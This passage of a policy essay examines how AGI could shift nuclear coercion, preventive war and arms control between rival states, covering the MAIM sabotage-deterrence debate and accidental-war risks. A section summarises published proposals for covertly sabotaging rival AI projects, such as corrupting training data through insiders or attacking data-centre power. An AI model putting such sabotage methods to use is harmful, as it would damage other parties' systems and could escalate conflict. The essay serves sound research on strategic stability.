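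His explanation fits the island calculation. A state with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk. If better weapons cut the leader's expected loss from 1,000 to 400, the risk it will accept rises from about 1 percent to 2.4 percent, just above the rival's 2 percent. The leader would then win the dispute even though it cared half as much about the island as its rival did.

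The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Kroenig looks only at disputes between nuclear powers and counts a state as successful if it achieves its goals by any means, including keeping what it already has. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change that the target accepts peacefully. They object that about 85 percent of the entries in the database he used contain no coercive threat. For example, the database records the rescue of hostages in the Congo in 1964 as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although Washington demanded nothing from Moscow.

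Kroenig replies that the line between deterrence and compellence is often unclear. In 1962 the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. That was compellence if the status quo included the missiles and deterrence if it didn't. Kroenig also finds it implausible that conventionally weaker states make more successful threats, as some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistical tests seem to show.

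One possible explanation for that odd result is that strong states ask for more, so a strong country demanding a province and a weak one demanding a village could succeed equally often. A target may also refuse a much stronger state because it fears that giving in would lead to another demand. And a target that expects to lose may give in before anyone makes an open threat, so the data would leave out the stronger state's easiest successes.

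Kroenig finds that conventional superiority helps states in general, but that the benefit disappears between nuclear-armed states. If he is right, a robot army would give the leader much less influence over China or Russia than over countries without nuclear weapons.

Neither data set can settle the matter. In *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that having weapons that could survive an attack seemed to matter more than having more weapons, though they warn that the sample is small. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, Bell and Macdonald (2019) argue that nuclear crises follow several different logics, so it's unsurprising that the findings change with the choice of cases.

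Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, point out that in most of the disputes in both studies, nobody made a nuclear threat. They find only ten real attempts at nuclear compellence since 1945, with three plausible successes: against Japan in 1945, over Cuba in 1962 and against China in 1969. They argue that in most crises each side already knows the other's strength, and those who expect to lose drop out early. The remaining opponents are well matched, so an advantage in weapons no longer predicts who will win.

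Japan was different because the bomb came as a surprise. Its government had not taken such a weapon into account when it chose to keep fighting, although the Soviet declaration of war in the same week also influenced its surrender. By this reasoning, the leading country would have the best chance of forcing a concession just after revealing an ability nobody expected. Rivals that had watched it build robots for three years would already have decided what they were willing to fight for.

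### Fighting below the nuclear level

Mutual assured destruction may make smaller wars between two nuclear powers safer to start, because each expects the other not to use nuclear weapons. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. A leader with conventional dominance could therefore benefit from its robots in such wars while nuclear deterrence still held.

The leader would seize something limited, such as an island, and stop. The rival would then have to accept the loss or widen the war. In the earlier example, the rival cared more about the island and could hold out longer than the leader as the risk of nuclear war rose. But once the leader holds the island, the rival has to raise that risk itself to get the island back. If doing so carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, a rival willing to accept only 2 percent would give up the island.

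*Threading the Needle* (2025) examines 13 demands that nuclear powers backed with threats of this kind. In the five cases that worked, the challenger had both a military option strong enough to succeed but limited enough to avoid escalation, and nuclear forces that could survive an attack. The match is less impressive because the researcher already knew how each crisis ended when judging whether these conditions were present. Two of the other eight demands also come from the war in Ukraine, which was still going on.

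The clearest comparison is the 1999 conflict between India and Pakistan, when each had an estimated eight nuclear warheads. Early that year, Pakistani troops occupied empty mountain posts in the Kargil area, 8 to 12 kilometres inside Indian-held Kashmir. India sent infantry and later aircraft to retake the posts but forbade them to cross the ceasefire line. India recaptured an important peak on 4 July, and Pakistan announced its withdrawal the same day.

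In December 2001, militants attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised its army and demanded that Pakistan hand over 20 people and stop supporting militants in Kashmir. The military balance had hardly changed, but no limited operation could have forced Pakistan to do these things, and India didn't get what it wanted. Better robots might not have helped, because it is much harder to make another government police its own territory than to retake a mountain.

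AGI could still let the leader succeed at a wider range of limited military operations. Fast, precise robots might take an objective before the rival could organise a defence, without attacking its nuclear bases. The rival could respond by making limited war more dangerous, threatening to use nuclear weapons early as Pakistan has done, and as NATO did when it feared that the Soviet army was stronger. Such threats raise the chance of an accident, but they may be the cheapest way to deter an army that a country can't beat.

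Allies are more exposed than the nuclear powers that protect them. President Charles de Gaulle of France doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York to save Paris. If China reached AGI first and used robots to seize Taiwan, an American president would face a similar choice. The United States has long reassured allies by stationing soldiers on their territory, since an attack that killed thousands of Americans would be hard to ignore. Replacing those soldiers with robots would reassure allies less, even if the robots fought better.

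### How would other countries respond?

Sechser and Fuhrmann expect that a state which used nuclear weapons to enforce a demand would face sanctions, isolation, hostile alliances and new nuclear programmes. A leader that used robots instead might provoke a milder reaction, whose severity would depend on what it did with them.

Countries don't always unite against the strongest state. The political scientist Stephen Walt argues that states form alliances against threats rather than against power as such. In April 1949, 11 countries formed NATO with the United States, then the only nuclear power, because the Soviet army was closer and frightened them more. Ten formerly communist countries joined between 1999 and 2004, when American dominance was at its height, including Romania and Bulgaria, whose governments the United States had failed to influence in 1945.

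A leader with AGI might find it harder than the United States did to seem unthreatening. The United States needed its allies' bases, troops and factories, which gave them some influence over it. A country with a robot army would need allies less, and they would have less reason to trust its promises. An opposing alliance would still have trouble matching it, since pooling its members' factories wouldn't give it AGI. The alliance would probably have to form around the country with the second-best AI.

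Many small countries would probably accommodate the leader. During the Cold War, Finland kept its democracy and market economy but avoided foreign policies that would anger Moscow. Amodei's proposal to share the benefits of AI with countries that support a democratic coalition would make accommodation more attractive.

If nuclear weapons could still stop the leader but no conventional army could, other countries might want nuclear weapons of their own. Even Britain, America's closest ally, decided to build a bomb in 1947 after Congress ended their atomic cooperation. Japan has more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its territory. That is enough for about 1,000 bombs at the International Atomic Energy Agency's figure of eight kilograms each, although plutonium from power reactors is harder to use. In a 2022 poll, 71 percent of South Koreans wanted their country to have nuclear weapons.

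A country trying to build a bomb would be vulnerable until it finished. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. A leader with AGI would be better at finding secret programmes and could attack them with less risk to its own people. It might therefore prevent some countries from getting the bomb, while giving many more a reason to try.

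### Economic and cyber pressure

The leader might prefer to get its way without fighting. If AGI made its economy much larger than any other country's, the leader could withhold trade, technology and access to its AI from countries that opposed it.

Economic pressure can work even on a nuclear power. In 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. The Soviet Union made nuclear threats against them, and the United States refused to help stop a run on the pound until Britain agreed to a ceasefire. Britain gave up within days. It depended heavily on American money, and neither its survival nor its own territory was at stake.

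Rivals that see a demand as a threat to their survival have been much harder to coerce. 80,000 Hours reports Winter-Levy's estimate that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet American sanctions have not ended the war in Ukraine. In Forethought's example of runaway growth, the leader's advantage is still smaller than that after nine years. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and still can't make it give up its nuclear weapons.

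Those ratios may understate the pressure a leader with AGI could apply. Russia can sell oil to China and India, and North Korea can trade with China. If the leader were the only supplier of AI that every modern economy needed, its customers would have no other source. But with several countries only months behind, a customer could switch to a slightly worse product, and a threat to cut off supplies would encourage it to switch.

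Cyberattacks have a poor record of forcing concessions. Weisiger notes that they have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges but didn't end its nuclear programme. AGI could make cyberattacks far more destructive, but they would still be hard to use as threats. To make a threat convincing, the attacker might have to reveal the weakness it planned to exploit, which the target could then repair. An attack that shut down a nuclear-armed state's electricity supply could also provoke the retaliation the leader was trying to avoid.

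The leader could dominate much of the world's business even if its nuclear rivals refused to obey it. It could set technical standards, attract the best scientists and decide which countries received the most advanced medicines and machines. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect its government from invasion, but they give it little say over what happens elsewhere. A larger rival that fell far enough behind might also be safe from invasion but steadily lose influence abroad.

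## Would rivals attack before the lead became decisive?

A rival that expected to lose its independence would have a strong reason to act before the leader could make full use of AGI. It would probably start with espionage and covert sabotage. It would be much less likely to bomb a nuclear-armed leader's data centres, because it would have to accept a risk of nuclear war and be fairly sure that the lead would become decisive.

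### Why might a rival strike first?

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) set out the logic of preventive war. War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments can usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting. But when power is about to shift, the side that is growing stronger can't bind itself to treat the other well, because nobody could make it keep that promise later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

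Suppose the leader and the rival share something worth 1 each year, such as territory and influence. If the rival fights now, it can expect to keep 0.4 this year and every year afterwards. If it waits, the leader will gain a decisive advantage, and the rival will get nothing from next year on. Let δ be the weight the rival gives each year compared with the year before. Fighting is then worth 0.4/(1 − δ) to it. The most the leader can offer for peace is everything this year, which is worth 1, so the rival fights if

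0.4/(1 − δ) > 1,

which is true whenever δ is above 0.6. Most governments probably care about next year more than that. If δ is 0.9, fighting is worth 4, or four times the leader's best offer.

The rival would have less reason to fight if it expected to keep something after the shift. With δ at 0.9, it would agree to peace if it got all of the stakes this year and could count on a third of them in later years. Its nuclear weapons might secure that third. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI would give a country only limited leverage over nuclear powers, so governments have less reason to take extreme measures to stop someone else from getting it first. If he is right that AGI couldn't disarm a nuclear rival, the rival would have little need to attack.

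### How does the risk of nuclear war change the choice?

An attack on a nuclear-armed leader could bring nuclear retaliation. If that risk makes war worse than getting nothing, even a rival that expects to get nothing from peace does better by not attacking. Nuclear deterrence therefore restrains preventive war as well as conquest. The exception is a government that considers domination by its enemy as bad as nuclear war, a view some people expressed during the Cold War as "Better dead than Red".

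A real government would be certain of neither the decisive lead nor the nuclear war. Suppose the rival now has half of the stakes and will keep them unless the leader gains a decisive advantage, which has probability p. A limited attack prevents the shift and leaves the rival with 0.4 a year, as before, but there is a probability q that the attack leads to nuclear war. The rival values nuclear war at −50, a loss ten times as large as the value of everything it now has. With δ at 0.9, it attacks if

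4(1 − q) − 50q > 5 − 4.5p.

| Risk that the attack leads to nuclear war | How likely a decisive lead must seem before the rival attacks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 2% | 46% |
| 5% | 82% |
| 7% or more | Even certainty isn't enough |

The value of −50 is only an illustration, and a government that feared nuclear war more would need even stronger evidence. But the calculation explains why a rival might sabotage a project it would never bomb. Secret sabotage carries little risk of nuclear war, so it could be worthwhile even if a decisive lead seemed fairly unlikely, whereas missile strikes on American soil might not be worthwhile even if the rival were certain of such a lead. The calculation assumes that every attack succeeds, but sabotage small enough to hide will often achieve less.

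### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the best reason to race for superintelligence is also a reason for rivals to attack. People who want the United States to race usually say that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If other governments believe this too, they should see an American project as a threat to their survival. Katzke and Futerman claim only that anyone who accepts the premise should also expect this danger, not that the premise is true. They add that American advocates have given China and Russia grounds for concern. Amodei, for example, hoped that military superiority could lead to an "eternal 1991", meaning that the United States and its allies would keep the kind of dominance they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

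They see three ways for a country to race without a serious risk of war, and doubt all of them. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the country would have nobody to race against. The country might hide its project, but that would be hard because the work needs enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers. Or its rivals might think they could win the race themselves. They would then have less reason to attack, but the race would be so close that the leader would have no time for safety.

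Rivals that can steal the leader's work can keep up, which keeps the lead small. Preventing theft protects the lead but gives rivals more reason to use force. Tight security also tends to concentrate a project in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly resorted to military conflict, though players in a game don't face the real consequences of war.

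The argument is much weaker if leaders doubt that AGI would be decisive, because a government needs less confidence to join a race than to start a war. A president who sees a 10 percent chance that it will be decisive might still fund AGI development as insurance, especially since AGI would have many other uses. In the table, a rival with the same belief wouldn't attack even if there were no risk of nuclear war. Two countries could race for years without either having a good reason to strike.

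A rival that doubted the leader would gain a decisive lead might quickly change its mind if the leader's AI began to improve itself at great speed. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be most likely at that point. Until then, they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was willing to risk nuclear war. A race could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. In such a war, either side might attack the other's data centres even if AI hadn't caused the fighting.

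A rival may also prefer to let the leader finish. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection as Fearon, suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first because it expects to be better at using the technology. An attack would then be counterproductive because it could destroy research China hoped to steal.

### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

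Hendrycks and colleagues agree that rivals wouldn't wait for a leader to dominate them, but they expect sabotage to be enough to stop it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. No major power would try for a strategic monopoly, because it would expect another to disable its project before it was finished. They think this already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

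"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly serious attacks. A rival would begin with espionage, perhaps by hacking the phones and workplace messages of AI researchers. It could then move to covert sabotage, such as paying an insider to corrupt the training data or hacking the software that handles faulty chips. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the developers might blame bad luck. If sabotage failed, the rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

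Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to remain stable by itself, so they want governments to explain to one another how they view each step. They also want companies to build large data centres far from cities, and governments to agree not to fortify these sites. They compare such an agreement to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. Inspections would help a rival tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades, but see it as a way to give countries time to develop better verification methods.

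The analogy with nuclear deterrence fails in one important respect, because MAIM requires a country to act before an enemy's project succeeds, when it can only estimate how dangerous the project is. A country retaliates with nuclear weapons after an enemy has attacked, when there can be little doubt about what happened.

### Objections to the sabotage standoff

The idea drew several critical replies in 2025, including *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, *Refining MAIM* by David Abecassis, and a RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. Delaney later collected the main arguments on both sides in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

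One objection is that there are no clear red lines. An AI project becomes more dangerous by degrees, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. The leader could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Delaney answers that an unclear limit can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably send more aircraft if it knew that none would be shot down. A rival could also show its limits by starting with small attacks. That would work if an intelligence explosion took years, but if it took a few months, there might not be time for a warning and a response.

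Another problem is that a rival may not know what is happening inside the leader's laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single undiscovered software flaw could be enough to spy on most companies, but learning what a company has built is easier than predicting how the technology will affect the balance of power. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, an American breakthrough could take them by surprise. The need for visibility also implies that someone who wants MAIM to work should oppose the very best security for American AI companies, since China would find it harder to see what they were doing and might turn to missiles sooner.

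The leader could try to make its data centres harder to destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that building them deep underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. Dispersal may be more effective if developers could spread one training run over many ordinary sites, because an attacker would have to hit a large number of them. Delaney answers that chips are still highly concentrated, and that reorganising them would give the rival time to catch up. He adds that a rival might not have to destroy anything. It could claim to have hidden malicious code in the leader's AI, and the leader might then be afraid to use that AI in weapons.

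Escalation is the hardest problem to solve. AI facilities are closely connected to the economy and the armed forces, so the leader might treat an attack on them as the start of a larger war. The leader also couldn't deter such an attack just by threatening to destroy the rival's AI in return. Mueller compares that exchange to giving up a rook to take a queen in chess, and a rival that was losing the race might accept it. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and carrying out that threat would bring both countries closer to nuclear war.

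Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues expect. The same estimates imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. These are one analyst's judgements, and he accepts that the steps affect one another, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

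Other researchers think an attack is less likely than that. Rendall and colleagues say it's hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They draw on *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Burdette and his colleagues at the low end of the range of opinion and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Mueller cites the working paper for the opposite danger, that a country with AGI might attack its rivals to stop them from getting it too.

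### What have countries done about rivals' nuclear programmes?

American officials considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes in their early years and decided against it both times. In 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week if ordered to. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, had proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

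China was a more tempting target because it didn't yet have a bomb. In 1963 the Kennedy administration tried to find out whether the Soviet Union would support action against the Chinese programme, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers concluded that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one the next month. During border clashes with China in 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union didn't attack them.

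Countries have bombed nuclear sites when the target had no nuclear weapons and the attacker expected to withstand the response. The results have varied.

| Attack | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Iraq expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, which ended after the Gulf War of 1991 |
| Israel on a Syrian reactor, 2007 | Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it |
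| Israel and the United States on Iranian enrichment sites, 2025 | Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. Early American estimates of the delay ranged from months to about two years |

Stuxnet, the closest precedent for covert sabotage, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced.

This record suggests that a nuclear-armed leader would probably be safe from air strikes, though the cases are few and nobody believed that any of those programmes would let its owner rule the world. AI software is easier to save than a nuclear programme, because a company that loses a data centre can keep copies of its models elsewhere, although it still has to replace the chips. But a short delay would matter more, since a six-month setback would cancel most of America's seven-month AI lead over China, whereas setting Iran back by six months didn't remove the threat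 that worried Israel.

### American planning for an attack on Chinese AI

Most of this debate assumes that China would be the attacker, but Washington has started to discuss the reverse. In August 2026 CNAS recommended that American officials rehearse how and when they might block a Chinese AGI project, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China got it first. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Jacob Stokes wants agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency to take part. He calls missile and bomb attacks "the most dangerous" option, but notes that conventional weapons could destroy a data centre.

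Stokes wants officials to work out in advance what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures, but he isn't proposing an attack. Planning ahead is better than deciding for the first time during a crisis. RAND already runs exercises in which participants play the president's most senior security advisers and respond to a sudden development in AI. The technology website Futurism objected that AGI is still a fantasy and that fear of it could become an excuse to prepare for war. Public discussion of bombing Chinese data centres also gives Beijing a reason to fortify them and to plan attacks of its own.

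### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller sorts the ways to discourage an attack into denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial means making an attack likely to fail, for example by guarding data centres, keeping spare capacity or spreading the work among allies. The defender pays most of the cost at the start, and the attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. Denial also works badly against attacks that cost almost nothing. A government wouldn't send an army on a mission with a 5 percent chance of success, but it might well try a cyberattack with those odds.

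Punishment relies on the threat of retaliation, which is believable against a large missile strike because the victim would know who launched it. The threat is much less believable against a fire or software fault that could have been an accident. A country could make its threats more convincing by putting data centres near cities, since an attack that killed civilians would be harder to ignore. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend building them away from cities, because they want attacks on AI to stay limited. This would save lives in an attack, but it might also make attacking more tempting.

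Reassurance means making peace look better to the rival, for instance by sharing technology or being more open about what the leader is building. It can conflict with denial, because a leader that protects its data centres perfectly gives its rival no way to stop a bid for domination. Leaving them exposed, however, invites sabotage. Mueller thinks better methods of tracing secret attacks would be useful under any strategy. He also advises whoever is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do in a war, because a rival will act on what it believes. American AI companies have the opposite incentive, since bold predictions help them attract investors.

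*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States focus on being able to survive a rival's progress, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. A country confident that it could withstand a rival's AGI would have less need to attack first or to win the race regardless of the consequences. This strategy would help most if AGI gave its owner a large advantage that others could still resist, and least if AGI could disarm a nuclear power within months.

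### Could the leader promise restraint?

The commitment problem would disappear if the leading country could prove that it would never use AGI to destroy a rival's government. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. Countries usually make promises credible by attaching a penalty to breaking them, such as the embarrassment a president would face for abandoning a public pledge. But a country with a decisive advantage might not care about embarrassment, and a fine that seems enormous today might be trivial after years of explosive economic growth. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if they benefited. Even a sincere promise might not last, because governments change and great power could change the intentions of the people who hold it.

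Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make an attack on other countries difficult or impossible. A developer could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that tells its AI how to behave. Delaney suggests that such an AI should also block attempts to build a replacement that lacks this rule. But a rival would need a way to check that the rule was there, and the American government might not want to restrict itself.

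Complete trust may not be necessary, because the rival might also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy the rival. If the rival gives each of these an 80 percent chance, the danger seems about 51 percent likely. In the earlier table, that is enough to justify an attack that carries a 2 percent risk of nuclear war. If the chance that the United States would use its advantage to destroy the rival fell to 60 percent, the total would fall to 38 percent and the rival would no longer attack. A promise might not have to last forever either, if the rival expected to catch up. However, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in a 2025 defence of MAIM that states can't trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them.

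### Could rivals agree not to race?

Whether countries could agree to stop depends partly on what each would gain by cheating. People who favour racing often see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with a hypothetical example in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other side races.

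Katzke and Futerman think a trust dilemma is more accurate. In their example, each country gets 10 if neither races and only 2 if it races alone, because even the winner would risk war, losing control of its AI and losing its democracy. If both race, each gets 1, and a country that holds back while the other races gets 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability r, it should hold back too when

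10r > 2r + (1 − r),

or when r is more than one in nine. It would need to be only about 11 percent confident in its rival, so verification could be far from perfect.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that racing alone is much worse than mutual restraint. If a government believed that winning alone was worth 12, it would race even if it trusted its rival completely. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds the superintelligence. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

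Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control would work. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" where civilian and military uses look almost identical and both are spread throughout society. Inspectors who saw enough to catch a cheat would also see military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would give military AI distinct hardware or other visible markers. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. The markers could help inspectors recognise military systems, but inspectors still couldn't tell whether a civilian laboratory was close to superintelligence.

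Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to control than AI in general, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres, which are visible to satellites. They concede this could change if developers learned to train such systems across many sites or with far fewer chips. Satellites also can't show what chips inside a building are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could read the code on site and report only whether the laboratory was following the rules. Both governments would first have to agree on an AI that neither could secretly influence.

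Amodei made a related proposal in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reported that he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Evaluators could eventually provide evidence for an international agreement, although Beijing would have little reason to trust people American companies had chosen. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei still wants the United States to have an overwhelming advantage, and asks how China would react to that.

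President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further discussions, according to CNAS. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The governments planned another exchange by November. An incident channel could keep one side from mistaking a power failure for sabotage, but it wouldn't limit what either side builds or provide for inspections.

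## Could the contest cause a nuclear war nobody chose?

A race for a decisive advantage could lead to an accidental nuclear war even if AGI never made it possible to disarm a nuclear rival. A rival that fears for its weapons may prepare to fire them sooner and with less checking, which makes a false alarm or a misread manoeuvre more dangerous. Nobody can reliably estimate the extra risk, because the evidence consists mostly of near misses.

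### Why would a rival fire on a warning?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system showed one American missile approaching, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the Serpukhov-15 command centre outside Moscow (Nazir and Imtiaz, *The Algorithm and the Bomb*). He reported a malfunction. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and investigators concluded that sunlight on high clouds had caused the false alarm. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. That may overstate the risk, since Petrov controlled no weapons and his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch.

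Soviet leaders were already worried about a surprise attack. The United States was about to put missiles in West Germany that Moscow feared could reach its command posts in about ten minutes. A 1990 report by the American president's intelligence advisers describes a KGB computer model that compared the two countries' strength. By 1984 its estimate of Soviet strength was 45 percent of the American level, close to the 40 percent that the KGB considered dangerously inferior. The United States wasn't planning to attack, but its growing lead made an attack seem more likely to Moscow.

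That matters because leaders can't judge an alarm by the quality of their satellites alone. Let p be the chance of a real attack on a given day, d the chance that the system detects it, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

pd/(pd + (1 − p)f).

The table assumes that the system detects 99 percent of real attacks. The other values are also only illustrations.

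| Chance of a real attack that day | Alarm is genuine, with one false alarm in 10,000 days | Alarm is genuine, with one in 100,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (a quiet year) | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 (a severe crisis) | 91% | 99% |

A satellite alarm that is almost certainly false in a quiet year would probably be real if it came during a crisis. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, leaders would be more inclined to act on each one that still occurred.

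Leaders also have to weigh two possible mistakes. Firing at a false alarm starts a nuclear war, which does a harm of M. Waiting during a real attack may cost them the weapons they need to retaliate, which does an additional harm of W. If they think the alarm has a chance q of being genuine, they fire when

q > M/(M + W).

Suppose M is 100. For a country with most of its warheads safe on submarines at sea, W might be only 5, so its leaders would wait unless they were more than 95 percent sure that an attack was under way. For a country that expected an attack to disarm it, W might be 100, and its leaders would fire if they were more than 50 percent sure. In a severe crisis with the less reliable warning system, only the second country would fire.

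The leader could therefore make an accidental war more likely by convincing its rival that AGI had made the rival's weapons vulnerable, whether or not that was true.

### Bigger arsenals and weapons on the move

A rival that had years to prepare could build more weapons. Suppose it wants to land 30 warheads on the leading country after suffering a first strike. If it expects 10 percent of its warheads to survive and missile defences to stop half of those, it needs 600. If better AI reduces survival to 5 percent and defences stop 80 percent of the survivors, it needs 3,000. A larger arsenal makes a disarming strike harder, which should make a crisis less dangerous. But the leading country would see only that its rival had five times as many warheads, and might expand its own forces in response.

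Something similar happened in the 1960s. The United States began putting several warheads on each missile partly because it expected the Soviet Union to build large missile defences. The Soviet Union built only a small system around Moscow, but it copied the multiple warheads. Each side could then threaten several enemy silos with a single missile, which made silos more vulnerable.

Governments can also build up arms to counter a lead that a rival doesn't have. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead. AI makes this mistake easier to make, since an analyst can count ships and missiles but can't easily tell how well a rival's software would perform in battle.

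A rival could disperse its launchers and submarines within days. This would protect the weapons and so reduce the pressure to fire them on warning of an attack, but it would also look like preparation to attack. If the leading country could track the launchers only while they were in their garrisons, it might strike before they left.

Dispersed weapons are also harder to supervise. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

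A government that expects to lose contact with its forces may give commanders advance permission to fire nuclear weapons, which strategists call pre-delegation. President Dwight Eisenhower did this for some American commanders in the 1950s. Horowitz thinks AI could bring the practice back by speeding up conventional war, because leaders might fear losing before they could make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. One reason for doubt, he adds, is that nuclear powers have always planned for the possibility of losing a conventional war, often under great time pressure.

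### How far would a state automate its nuclear forces?

The Soviet Union went further than pre-delegation with Perimeter, a system also called Dead Hand. In most of the accounts Horowitz cites, the system would check for signs of a nuclear attack, then try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack. Researchers still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

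Perimeter may have made an accidental war less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that leaders who knew their forces could retaliate without them would feel less need to fire at a doubtful alarm, which would reduce W in the earlier formula. But a fault in Perimeter itself could have started a war, perhaps after an earthquake or accident had cut communications.

Horowitz mainly argues that a country's confidence in its second-strike capability governs how much of this risk it will accept. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack gains little from automation and can keep slower, older procedures, while one that fears losing its nuclear forces in the first hour may accept an unreliable machine because being unable to retaliate looks worse. He suggests that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo fits this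 pattern, since Russia relies heavily on nuclear forces to make up for weaker conventional ones. The US Air Force, by contrast, decided to keep a crew aboard its new B-21 bomber, partly because the aircraft can carry nuclear weapons.

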